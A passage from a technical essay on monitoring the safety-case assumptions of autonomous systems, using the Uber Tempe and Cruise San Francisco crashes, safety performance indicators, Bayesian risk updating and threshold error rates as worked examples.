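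The method still relies heavily on judgement. Identifying what could foreseeably happen to defeat a claim takes experience, and two teams would probably give different answers. The method requires them to ask the question about every element of the argument and leaves a record that others can criticise. It also takes time, since a real safety case may have hundreds of elements, each open to several challenges.

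There is no evidence yet that the method leads to better monitoring than a good engineer's own list would. The 2023 paper demonstrates the method on one simplified example. It leaves case studies by independent engineers and observation of the resulting monitors in operation to later work.

Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, recommend combining top-down and bottom-up approaches to choosing what a vehicle should measure. Their process comes from a German research project with four prototype vehicles. Safety engineers work down from the safety requirements or the safety argument to the quantities to measure, while the specialists who build each function work up from what they know about how it can fail. The process includes the specialists because systematic methods often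 miss implicit assumptions that an expert would notice, especially in older, poorly documented components. Schubert and colleagues want the quantities chosen early because they affect which sensors, processors and software interfaces the vehicle needs.

### The 2018 collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving system in a Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the group had no formal safety plan. The assumptions below are therefore reconstructed from the design and procedures described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving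 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's software classified each object it detected and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, adds that the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed.

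The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, and later between bicycle and unknown object. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to act. It was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision.

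Avoiding the collision then depended on the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. It gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Arizona's weak oversight, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

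Applied to this design, the method might have produced the following entries.

| Assumption | Challenge claim | Possible counter-evidence before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The car can handle people who cross away from a crossing, without giving them that goal | People cross there and the software does not predict their path | Operators' encounters with such people; video from the outward-facing cameras |
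| An object keeps its classification long enough for the software to follow it | Classifications change so often that the software loses the object's track | Logs of earlier trips, if they contained similar changes |
| The operator watches the road and takes over in time | Operators look away for seconds at a time | Video from the inward-facing camera; known breaches of the phone policy |
| One operator can do the work of two | Supervision is worse with one operator | Comparison of cabin video from before and after the change |

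Uber had many chances to observe people crossing the road away from crossings. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians. The NTSB report describes these encounters as routine in one passage and occasional in another, so their frequency is uncertain. Uber's training course also used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing in unexpected places. The instructors expected a situation that the software's designers had not provided for, and anyone who compared the course with the design could have noticed the conflict without field data.

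Cabin video could have refuted the assumption about the operator. Uber recorded its operators on video, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Nine received further training and nine lost their jobs. Uber kept no record of how many checks it made, so nobody knows what share of offenders it caught. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash, who had supervised the car on that route 73 times.

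A small number of random checks would have been enough. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. If a supervisor had checked ten random moments from a trip like that one, the chance of catching at least one downward look would have been 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or about 98%. One such look would have proved little, because operators also had to use a tablet mounted on the console, but several in one trip would have been a reason to watch the whole recording.

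In the autumn of 2017, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had noted unusual events on a laptop, which the driver could now do on a new tablet. This change should have triggered a review, just as a change to the vehicle should, because any earlier evidence about how well people supervised the car came from crews of two. The assumption about the operator was also likely to weaken as the software improved, since research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at noticing failures in automation that rarely fails.

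The crash record contained almost no warning. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit a bent bollard in one and a parked car in another, and in the other two a passer-by damaged a stationary test car. A company that monitored only collisions, the data it already had, would have learned mainly how often other vehicles hit its cars.

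Triggers copied from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example would have done little better. Uber had recalibrated the car's sensors five days earlier, within the six-month limit. Their ninth trigger is a failure of the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but the system reported no sensor failure on that trip. The count of missed pedestrians might also have stayed at zero, because the system detected the woman but misclassified her. The triggers have to come from the system's own safety case, and the definition of "missed detection" has to include objects whose paths the software cannot predict.

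According to Efrati, in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, Uber manager Robbie Miller told senior executives five days before the crash that the software was dangerous and that the backup drivers lacked proper training. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reports that current and former employees confirmed the claims to the publication that broke the story. The news site MyJoyOnline quotes Miller as saying that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February" and reports his complaint that managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks.

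These are press accounts of an internal complaint, not findings of the investigation. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in one month, which is hard to reconcile with 37 crashes and incidents in a year and a half. Miller may have counted minor damage or manual driving. If his complaint about the logs was accurate, better triggers alone would not have helped, because nobody would have read the data in time.

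The table above benefits from hindsight. An analyst in 2017 would have written dozens of other challenges, on subjects such as rain, roadworks and school buses, without knowing which one mattered. The method could still plausibly have produced the entries on jaywalkers and inattentive operators, since Uber trained its staff for jaywalkers and had rules against inattention. It is less likely to have produced the entry on changing classifications, which depends on a software detail that a safety engineer might not have known about.

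### Assumptions that are missing or too vague

The method starts from the elements of a safety case, so it misses assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as the assumption in the Tallinn example that only contact with the robot can hurt people. One way to find such assumptions is to ask, at each step of the argument, what else must be true for the evidence to support the claim. Another is to ask the specialists whom Schubert and colleagues bring in. An engineer who wrote Uber's path prediction would presumably have known that a new classification erased the track, and could have said so if asked what the software needed to work. A third is to keep at least one monitor that does not depend on a specific prediction. Incident reports serve this purpose in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's table, provided that the people filing them can describe events that fit no category on the form.

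A written assumption can be as useless for monitoring as an unwritten one if no observation would count against it. Claims that something is "appropriate" or "sufficient" are especially likely to have this problem. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's safety case claims that the design decisions for the detector were appropriate, and the published extract includes no challenge to that claim. In operation, evidence against such a claim can come only indirectly, through bugs or poor performance, and by then it is hard to tell which decision was at fault.

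Three of the invented delivery robot's assumptions show how to repair vague wording:

- Assumption A was that nothing near a signal looks like a green pedestrian light to the cameras. What something "looks like" to a camera is not observable. A better version is: "At every approved crossing, by day and by night, the classifier never reports green while the pedestrian signal is red." The city's record of signal times, set against the robot's log, can refute it.
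- Assumption C was that a remote operator answers within ten seconds and judges the scene correctly. This is two assumptions. Timestamps can refute the first. For the second, the company could write: "No operator sends a robot into the road while the pedestrian signal is red."
- Assumption E was that turning drivers give way. It becomes testable as: "When a robot is already on the crossing, turning vehicles slow or stop without the robot having to brake or retreat."

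The rewritten assumption C covers only part of what "judges the scene correctly" meant, because an operator could obey the signals and still send a robot in front of an ambulance. The safety case should keep the broad statement and list the testable ones beneath it, so that readers can see what remains unmonitored. "Never" may also be stricter than the argument needs. If the robot can tolerate an occasional error, the assumption should state a rate.

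### Assumptions in the training data

Some assumptions are never put into words. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, argues that developers of a learned component build assumptions into its architecture and training data, and that the test data reflect assumptions about where the system will be used. If 2% of the images used to train a signal classifier show crossings at night, the developers have in effect assumed that 2% is enough, even if nobody made that decision.

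Engineers can check part of this by comparing the data. They choose properties such as brightness, road surface and weather, sort the images into categories, and compare the share in each category with the share in operation. A simple measure of the difference is

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of the development images in category i and qᵢ is the share of the operational images. Suppose that 80% of the development images show daylight, 10% dusk and 10% night, while the robots' own images are 50% daylight, 10% dusk and 40% night. Then D is half of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3, or 0.3, meaning that 30% of the images would have to change category for the two sets to match.

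Out-of-distribution detection applies the same idea to single inputs. An algorithm estimates how much each new image differs from the training data, and the system can slow down or call for help if the difference is large. Ullrich and colleagues regard this as continuous monitoring of the assumptions in the training data. If those assumptions prove false, they say, the developers can narrow the conditions of use until the assumptions hold again, or change the system to cope with the new conditions.

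It matters whether engineers compare images from operation with the training data or the test data. The classifier may be unreliable on images unlike its training data. If images are unlike the test data, as in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's trigger, the test results provide little evidence of how the classifier performs on them. An image can resemble the training data and still belong to a kind that nobody tested.

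A large difference in the data does not show that the system is unsafe, since a new colour of bus shelter may make thousands of images unusual without causing any errors. Ullrich and colleagues say it is still unclear how shifts in the data affect safety, so a trigger based on such a comparison is a reason to check the classifier's outputs on the unusual images.

A small difference can be misleading too, because the training images can match the fleet's images on each property separately and still include few examples of some combinations. In a training set of 100,000 street images, for example, 20% might be taken at night, 2% might show a person crossing away from a crossing, and 0.5% might show someone pushing a bicycle. If these properties are independent, the expected number of images with all three is 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.005, which is two. The fleet's images could have the same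 percentages, giving D = 0 for each property, and the classifier would still have had almost no examples of someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crossing. Comparing combinations helps, but ten properties with three categories each give 59,049 combinations, most of them with few images or none.

The comparison also fails if the correct answer changes while the images stay the same. If a city changes the meaning of a flashing green light to "do not start to cross", the robots' cameras will record the same kinds of scene as before, but what the classifier learned will be wrong for some of them. To discover this, the company needs correct labels for recent images or notice of the new rule.

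Comparing images cannot test assumptions outside the learned component. Even if Uber's designers had trained the classifier on any number of jaywalkers, the prediction software would still not have assigned a jaywalker the goal of crossing the road. A review of the design or a test with a person in the middle of the road could have revealed this.

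## Setting indicators and updating the risk estimate

Some of the triggers in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's table are single events, such as a software version running without approval. Others depend on a rate, so engineers have to decide what to count, how much operation to count it over, and how many failures are too many.

Aviation authorities have long used safety performance indicators ("indicators" for short) for this purpose. The American standard UL 4600 adapted them to vehicles that drive without human supervision (third edition, UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, report that the standard defines an indicator by three parts: a metric, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. The metric is a number calculated from measurements, and the threshold separates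 acceptable values from unacceptable ones. The claim comes into doubt when the metric crosses the threshold.

Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, proposed this definition because an earlier, looser one let people call almost any performance figure an indicator. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes. Even a figure that clearly concerns safety needs a threshold. If a camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it, nobody can say whether that is good enough without knowing what the other sensors detect.

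Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add the exposure, meaning the amount of operation, or the number of demands on a function, over which events are counted. For the invented delivery robot, the assumption that a remote operator answers within ten seconds could have this indicator:

- Metric: the share of calls that wait longer than ten seconds.
- Threshold: 1%.
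- Exposure: the most recent 1,000 calls.
- Claim: a robot that cannot read the signal waits at the kerb and calls a remote operator.

A count of events can mislead without a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, gives the example of an air traffic control unit that records three altitude errors in July and six in August. If August had twice as many flights, the number of errors per flight stayed the same.

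Some metrics can't be measured directly. Schubert and colleagues give the probability of missing a pedestrian as an example, and suggest substitutes such as the perception software's estimate of its uncertainty, or the weather and time of day. These substitutes miss some errors. For example, a classifier's uncertainty estimate can be low even when it mistakes an advertisement for a green light.

### What a breach shows

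Koopman and Kane hold that when an indicator is breached, the claim it tests is false. Ratiu and colleagues agree, but point out that a claim can also be false without a breach, because an indicator measures only part of what the claim covers. In a large safety case, many claims have no indicator.

A safety claim can be false without the indicator registering a breach. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, report that a simulated traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. In simulated operation, they count a video frame as a breach if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. If the detector missed four out of ten cones in every frame, its detection rate would fall to 60% without causing a breach.

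A breached threshold doesn't always disprove the claim behind it. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. Koopman and Kane observe that a single incident may be the one allowed, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history. Even then, a breach can occur by chance, since a fleet whose true rate is exactly one per 100 million kilometres has a 26% chance of two or more incidents over that distance. A breach refutes a claim that something never happens, but it is only evidence against a claim about a rate. That evidence is weaker the more often a system that meets the claimed rate would breach the same threshold.

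### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have occurred, such as collisions per million kilometres. Leading indicators give warning before harm occurs. They include unexpected activations of a fail-safe and failures by one sensor to detect a pedestrian, since another sensor may still detect the pedestrian. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

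Koopman and Wagner (2020) explain in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that a company has to decide whether to deploy a self-driving car before it has enough crash data to be confident about the result, and that it should not wait for several fatal crashes before correcting a fault. If near misses are much more common than crashes, investigating them lets engineers correct causes before they lead to harm. For Uber's test cars, the share of driving time in which the operator looked away from the road would have been a leading indicator.

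Industries define leading and lagging indicators differently. ICAO classes any event that has already happened as lagging, including minor ones that might precede an accident. Its leading indicators concern the work of preventing accidents. In its bird strike example, how often staff scare birds away is a leading indicator, while radar detections of birds near the runway are lagging. An engineer using UL 4600 would probably call the radar detections leading, because they give warning of a strike. Anyone comparing two companies' indicators therefore needs to know how each company defines the terms.

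A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. UL 4600 recommends comparing predictions from leading metrics with lagging results and correcting the leading metrics where the two disagree. For example, a company that treats hard braking as a sign of danger should check whether the junctions with the most hard braking later have the most collisions. The cars may instead brake hardest where they are most cautious.

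### The aircraft that taxies itself

Ratiu and colleagues mainly ask whether a claim still holds. Denney and Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, also ask how much the risk has changed. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. The harm to avoid is running off the side of the runway. The example assumes a wet runway at dusk, poor visibility, no crosswind and a speed of 25 knots.

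Denney and Pai model the risk as a chain of events with barriers between them. A barrier is a safeguard that stops a cause from becoming a hazard, or a hazard from becoming harm. Engineers call a diagram of this chain a bow tie because causes fan out on one side of the hazard and consequences on the other. Here the hazard is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and its causes include a controller fault and obscured centreline markings. The perception failover is a barrier against obscured markings. It disengages the neural network when the network's position estimate can't be trusted. If the aircraft still strays too far, emergency braking should stop it before it leaves the runway.

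The integrity of a barrier is the probability that it works when needed. In the example, engineers tested the perception failover 32 times before deployment, and it failed 8 times. Denney and Pai represent what the engineers then know about its integrity, p, by a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of p between 0 and 1 is. With s successes and f failures in t tests, the height of the curve is proportional to

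p^(s − 1) × (1 − p)^(f − 1),

and its mean and variance are

mean = s / t, variance = (s × f) / (t² × (t + 1)).

For 24 successes and 8 failures, the distribution is Beta(24, 8). Its mean is 0.75 (24/32), its variance is 0.0057, and its standard deviation is about 0.075.

Next they set an indicator for the barrier. They treat an integrity from 0.825 (one standard deviation above the mean) to 1 (certainty) as a conservative sign that the barrier works at least as well as it did in the tests. From this range they derive a limit of two failures in ten taxi operations.

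The operator then relaxes the barrier to free the runway sooner, letting the neural network keep control until the aircraft has strayed further than the safety case assumed. In the next ten operations, the failover fails four times, which breaches the indicator. Denney and Pai insist that the definition of a failure must stay the same after such a change, because redefining it to match the new practice would remove the late disengagements from the count.

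If the barrier works with probability p each time, independently, the probability of y successes and x failures in n operations is

C(n, y) × p^y × (1 − p)^x,

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y operations succeed. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying this by the earlier curve gives the updated curve. The result is another Beta distribution, with the new counts added to the old:

Beta(s + y, f + x), with mean (s + y) / (t + n).

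Six successes and four failures turn Beta(24, 8) into Beta(30, 12). The mean falls to 30/42, or 0.714, and the variance to 0.0047.

Denney and Pai update the probability of obscured markings in the same way. They start with Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 0.05. They reason that the markings must have been obscured at least four times in the ten operations, because the failover failed four times. The updated distribution is Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 0.067.

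They then enter both new means into the risk model for the whole chain. The estimated probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000 taxi operations. To express the change, they use the risk ratio, the current estimate divided by the approved baseline:

2.386 / 1.5998 = 1.49.

Aviation engineers commonly sort risks into a grid of five levels of probability and five of severity. On such a grid, the overrun stays in the same "low" cell, so a manager who looked only at the grid would miss the increase of about half shown by the ratio.

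### Practical drift

The operator in the example then relaxes a second safeguard by allowing larger departures from the centreline. The emergency braking therefore starts later, and its estimated integrity falls to 0.96. The probability of an overrun rises to about 2.4 in 10,000, fifteen times the baseline. If the risk model multiplies the probabilities that successive barriers fail, the braking must have had an integrity of about 0.996 before. A fall from 0.996 to 0.96 makes the braking ten times as likely to fail.

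Each change has a sensible purpose, and it could be a long time before either causes an accident. If the chance of an overrun is 2.4 in 10,000 per taxi operation, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without one is 79%. An operator with that record could easily conclude that the original limits were too strict and relax another one. Practical drift, which also contributed to the loss of the fourth Watchkeeper, typically develops this way.

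Scott Snook's theory of practical drift holds that drift is inevitable in any system, however carefully designed. ICAO lists causes such as technology that doesn't work as predicted, procedures that staff can't follow under real conditions, and a shortage of resources. People find workarounds that keep the operation going, and some bypass a safeguard. Drift is easier to correct when people notice it early.

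Denney and Pai propose plotting the risk ratio over time and fitting a straight line to the values. A rising line indicates drift even if every value is tolerable. They distinguish practical drift, which arises from changes inside the system, from drift in the operating environment, such as markings wearing away. The remedy depends on the type of drift, since an operator can restore a barrier it has relaxed, but faded markings need repainting.

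### Recalculating the example

Denney and Pai present their numbers as illustrations, not as data from a real aircraft. The numbers are still worth checking because an engineer who used the same method would repeat its errors.

The indicator gives frequent false alarms. If the failover's integrity is still 0.75, the value from the tests, there is a 47% chance of more than two failures in ten, which counts as a breach. If the integrity has fallen to 0.60, there is a 17% chance that the indicator shows no breach. If the engineers consider these two values equally likely beforehand, the probability that the barrier has degraded is 64% after a breach and still 24% after a pass.

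The limit of eight successes in ten also doesn't follow from the reasoning behind it, because a rate of 0.80 is below the range of 0.825 to 1 that is supposed to justify it. A limit of nine successes would fall inside the range, but a barrier with an integrity of 0.75 would breach it 76% of the time. The problem comes from requiring the barrier to perform better in operation than it did in the tests.

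A more serious problem is that Denney and Pai count demands on the failover inconsistently. To update the failover barrier, they count ten demands, with six successes. To update the markings, they count only four occasions on which the markings were obscured. In this chain the failover responds to obscured markings, so its six successes would require six more such occasions. The discrepancy arises because they calculate successes by subtracting failures from the number of taxi operations. An operation that did not need the failover therefore counts as a success.

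Either number of demands can be made consistent. If there were four, the barrier failed on all of them, and its distribution becomes Beta(24, 12). If there were ten, the markings were obscured in every operation, and the distribution for obscured markings becomes Beta(20, 190). The table shows the results, assuming that the risk model multiplies the probability of obscured markings by the probability that the failover fails. Under that assumption, the published ratio of 1.49 implies that about 94% of the baseline risk comes through obscured markings, and the last column uses this share.

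| Demands counted | Mean integrity of the failover | Mean probability of obscured markings | Risk ratio for an overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: 10 for the barrier, 4 for the markings | 0.714 | 0.067 | 1.49 |
| 4 for both | 0.667 | 0.067 | about 1.7 |
| 10 for both | 0.714 | 0.095 | about 2.1 |

Both consistent counts give a higher risk than the published estimate, but they lead to different conclusions about the barrier. If its integrity were still 0.75, four or more failures in ten demands would happen 22% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence of a change. Four failures in four demands would happen only about 0.4% of the time. An engineer therefore needs to know how often the aircraft called on the failover, which can't be worked out from the number of taxi operations.

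Most of the increase in risk comes from obscured markings, although Denney and Pai attribute the ratio of 1.49 to the relaxed barrier. The estimated probability of obscured markings rose by a third, while the estimated probability that the failover fails rose by only a seventh. If the first probability had stayed at 0.05, the risk ratio would have been about 1.13. In Denney and Pai's terms, the example shows drift in the environment more than practical drift, and restoring the failover would remove only a small part of the increase.

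A ratio to an approved baseline shows whether the risk has grown, but not whether the baseline was acceptable. Denney and Pai allow one overrun in a million taxi operations overall. They suppose that a tenth of all operations take place under the example's conditions, and derive a limit of one in 100,000 for those conditions. The baseline of 1.60 in 100,000 is 1.6 times that limit, and the risk rises to 2.4 times the limit after the first relaxation and 24 times after the second. The limit is also generous, because a million operations include 100,000 under these conditions, and one overrun among them would use the whole allowance, leaving none for the other 900,000.

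### Combining test results with field results

The updated integrity of 0.714 is a weighted average of the test result and the field result:

(32 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.60) / 42 = 0.714.

The tests count for more because there were more of them. With 320 tests and the same failure rate, the ten operations would have lowered the estimate only to 0.745. A company that has run many tests therefore needs many bad results from the field before its estimate changes much.

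This makes sense if the tests represented real operation. Denney and Pai state this condition and expect the safety case to provide evidence for it. But field data are often supposed to check this very assumption. If the test runway had clear markings and the real ones don't, the 32 tests were run under different conditions, and adding them to the field results hides the difference. In the example, the operator has also relaxed the barrier since the tests, so the estimate of 0.714 combines results from the original and relaxed versions and may not be accurate for either.

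Engineers should therefore compare the test and field results before combining them. If the field results would be very unlikely at the tested integrity, as with four failures in four demands, they should set the test results aside and find out what changed. If the results are compatible, they can still report the estimates with and without the test data. If they start with no test data and treat every integrity as equally plausible, six successes in ten demands give a mean of 0.58. The difference between 0.58 and 0.714 shows how much the tests affect the estimate.

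A middle course is to give the earlier evidence less weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through this for an autonomous vehicle that moves to a new operating domain, where 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain replace about 120 in the new one. This ratio depends on a judgement made beforehand about how the domains compare. The paper bases that judgement on the share of adverse scenarios, which is 9% in the new domain and 14% in the old.

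Choosing the starting distribution is also difficult, because engineers rarely know enough to specify all of it. They may be able to say only that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from such a partial statement and uses the distribution consistent with it that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Denney and Pai have not yet tried this method in their framework, but they suggest it as a possible answer to doubts about estimating the probability of very rare accidents.

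Herd and Heinemann abandon the ordinary Bayesian update because they want confidence to fall at once after a breach. Their cone detector shows why. If five of the next ten video frames contain a breach, adding them to the 2,440 test results lowers the mean only from 0.957 to 0.955. They instead divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. For r successes and s breaches in a window of frames, the shares are

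belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

A window of ten frames without a breach gives a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If five of the ten frames contain breaches, belief and disbelief are both 0.42. The method first combines the result from the window with the existing opinion about the claim, which reduces the uncertainty. Then, if there were breaches, it moves some of the belief to disbelief. In the simulation, confidence in the detector drops immediately after a breach and recovers slowly.

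A quick warning is valuable, but the resulting figure is no longer an estimate of how often the detector works, so an engineer can't use it in a calculation like the one for the runway overrun. Herd and Heinemann also assume that successive windows are independent, although neighbouring stretches of video often show the same scene. Their simulator supplies the true position of every cone, which a car on the road does not have. A company could use their method for early warnings and an ordinary update for the risk estimate.

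### Choosing a threshold by its errors

A common way to set a threshold is to use past performance. In ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, an accident rate alternates between 3.5 and 2.5 over four years, giving a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The alert levels for the next year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which are one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. The method needs little data and no model of the system.

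This method detects sudden changes better than gradual ones, because the alert levels rise along with the rate. If a rate increases by the same amount every year, each new value is 2.24 standard deviations above the mean of the previous four, so it crosses the second level but never the third, however steep the increase. ICAO also acknowledges that such triggers suit purely technical systems, such as engines, better than systems that depend on people. A more basic problem for a safety case is that the levels show only whether performance has changed from the recent past, so an operator whose accident rate was always too high would get no alert.

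An engineer who knows what the safety case requires can choose the threshold by its error rates instead. This takes two values of the barrier's integrity: p₀, the value that the safety case expects, and p₁, a value so low that the company would want to know about it. A false alarm is a breach although the integrity is p₀. A miss is a pass although the integrity is p₁. If the indicator allows c failures in n demands, their probabilities are

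false alarm = Σ C(n, x) × (1 − p₀)^x × p₀^(n − x), for x from c + 1 to n,

miss = Σ C(n, x) × (1 − p₁)^x × p₁^(n − x), for x from 0 to c.

The following table gives the results for the perception failover, with p₀ = 0.75 and p₁ = 0.60.

| Demands | Failures allowed | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 47% | 17% |
| 10 | 3 | 22% | 38% |
| 10 | 4 | 8% | 63% |
| 50 | 16 | 10% | 16% |
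| 100 | 32 | 4% | 6% |

With ten demands, changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs more demands or must accept detecting only larger changes. If it needs to know only when the integrity has fallen to 0.50, thirty demands and a limit of eleven failures give about 5% false alarms and 10% misses. The value of p₁ should therefore come from the risk model. Engineers can lower the barrier's integrity in the model until the top claim no longer holds, then set p₁ somewhat above that point.

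The balance between the errors depends on what they cost. Let g be the probability that the barrier has degraded, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The expected cost of an indicator is then

(1 − g) × A × P(false alarm) + g × M × P(miss).

Suppose g is 10% and only ten demands are available. The best limit is two failures, the same as Denney and Pai's, if a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, and four if it is five times as bad. A limit that gives a false alarm almost half the time can therefore be reasonable, as long as someone investigates every breach. But after enough false alarms, people may stop investigating, as the Watchkeeper staff did when they came to see the fault codes as acceptable.

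The more often a company checks an indicator, the more false alarms it can expect. If an indicator has a 4% chance of a false alarm in each period, the chance of at least one in twelve independent periods is roughly 40%, and a company may have dozens of indicators. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists for a set time or number of observations. This filters out chance fluctuations but also gives a real fault longer to do harm. For a barrier against serious injury, the company could start investigating at the first breach and wait only before taking costlier steps, such as withdrawing the whole fleet.

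## Collecting data that would reveal a false assumption

An indicator's error rates hold only if the company counts failures correctly. Suppose the perception failover on the taxiing aircraft fails on 40% of demands, but the log records half of those failures as successes. The recorded failure rate is then 20%, which looks better than the 25% in the tests. Collecting more data doesn't help, because half the failures will still be recorded as successes.

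Perception is especially prone to this problem, because a vehicle that fails to detect an object does not log the failure. To find it, engineers need ground truth, a record of what was there that does not depend on the system under test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI systems have no stable ground truth, so their developers compare them with people or software that were never formally certified. Much field data has the same weakness, since the human reviewer or second detector used to check it can also be wrong.

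### How a Cruise robotaxi recorded a collision

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved forward with her underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, with many passages of Exponent's report blacked out.

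Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, which was also the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The taxi began to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its movement after the impact had a different explanation:

1. The software had tracked the woman as a pedestrian for more than half a minute, but its tracking became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. Just before the taxi did so, the lidar sensors used for tracking could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
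2. When the front bumper touched her, the software used the latest track to work out where the impact was. The track placed her beside the car, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.
3. For a side impact, the software chose to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
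5. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the taxi drove forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour and dragging the woman.
6. The left rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software treated the difference as a malfunction and stopped the car.

The software's conclusions therefore included a side impact, a pullover and a wheel problem, but not a person under the car. The raw data did contain evidence of her. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The anti-lock brakes activated as a front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated as she resisted the car's movement. Exponent found no failed sensors or software faults that could have contributed, so searching the log for broken components would not have explained what happened.

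A company needs to keep both the camera images and the system's classifications. Nobody could have shown that "side impact" was wrong without the images, or explained why the taxi moved without the classification.

Exponent's investigation relied on data and documents from Cruise, and Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticised the heavy redactions and described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. The redactions hide much of how the software graded collisions, so outsiders can't judge how often it might make the same error.

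### Ways to find what the system missed

The cheapest way to check a sensor is usually to compare it with another sensor on the same vehicle. If the lidar detects a person-sized object where the camera detects nothing, the vehicle can save both recordings for review. Reflections and posters will cause some false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

Two sensors also allow a rough estimate of what both missed. If the camera detects a pedestrians, the lidar detects b, and m of these are the same people, the total number present is about

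N = a × b / m,

provided that the two sensors' misses are independent. Suppose the camera detects 900 people, the lidar 800, and both detect 760. The formula gives a total of 947. Together the sensors detected 940 different people, so they seem to have missed only seven. But the misses are rarely independent, because a parked van can hide a person from both sensors. If 1,000 people were actually there, the sensors missed 60, and the estimate is far too low.

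Engineers can also work backwards from a detection. Once the software has recognised a pedestrian, they search the recording for the moment the sensors first had a clear view of that person. If the person was in clear view at 40 metres but the software reported them only at 15, it missed them for 25 metres. The vehicle has to store several seconds of raw data for each encounter, and the check misses anyone the software never recognises. Uber's test car in Tempe never classified the woman it killed as a pedestrian, so a check that started from recognised pedestrians would have skipped her. It also helps to look for tracks that vanish while the object should still be in view, which would cover cases like the Cruise collision.

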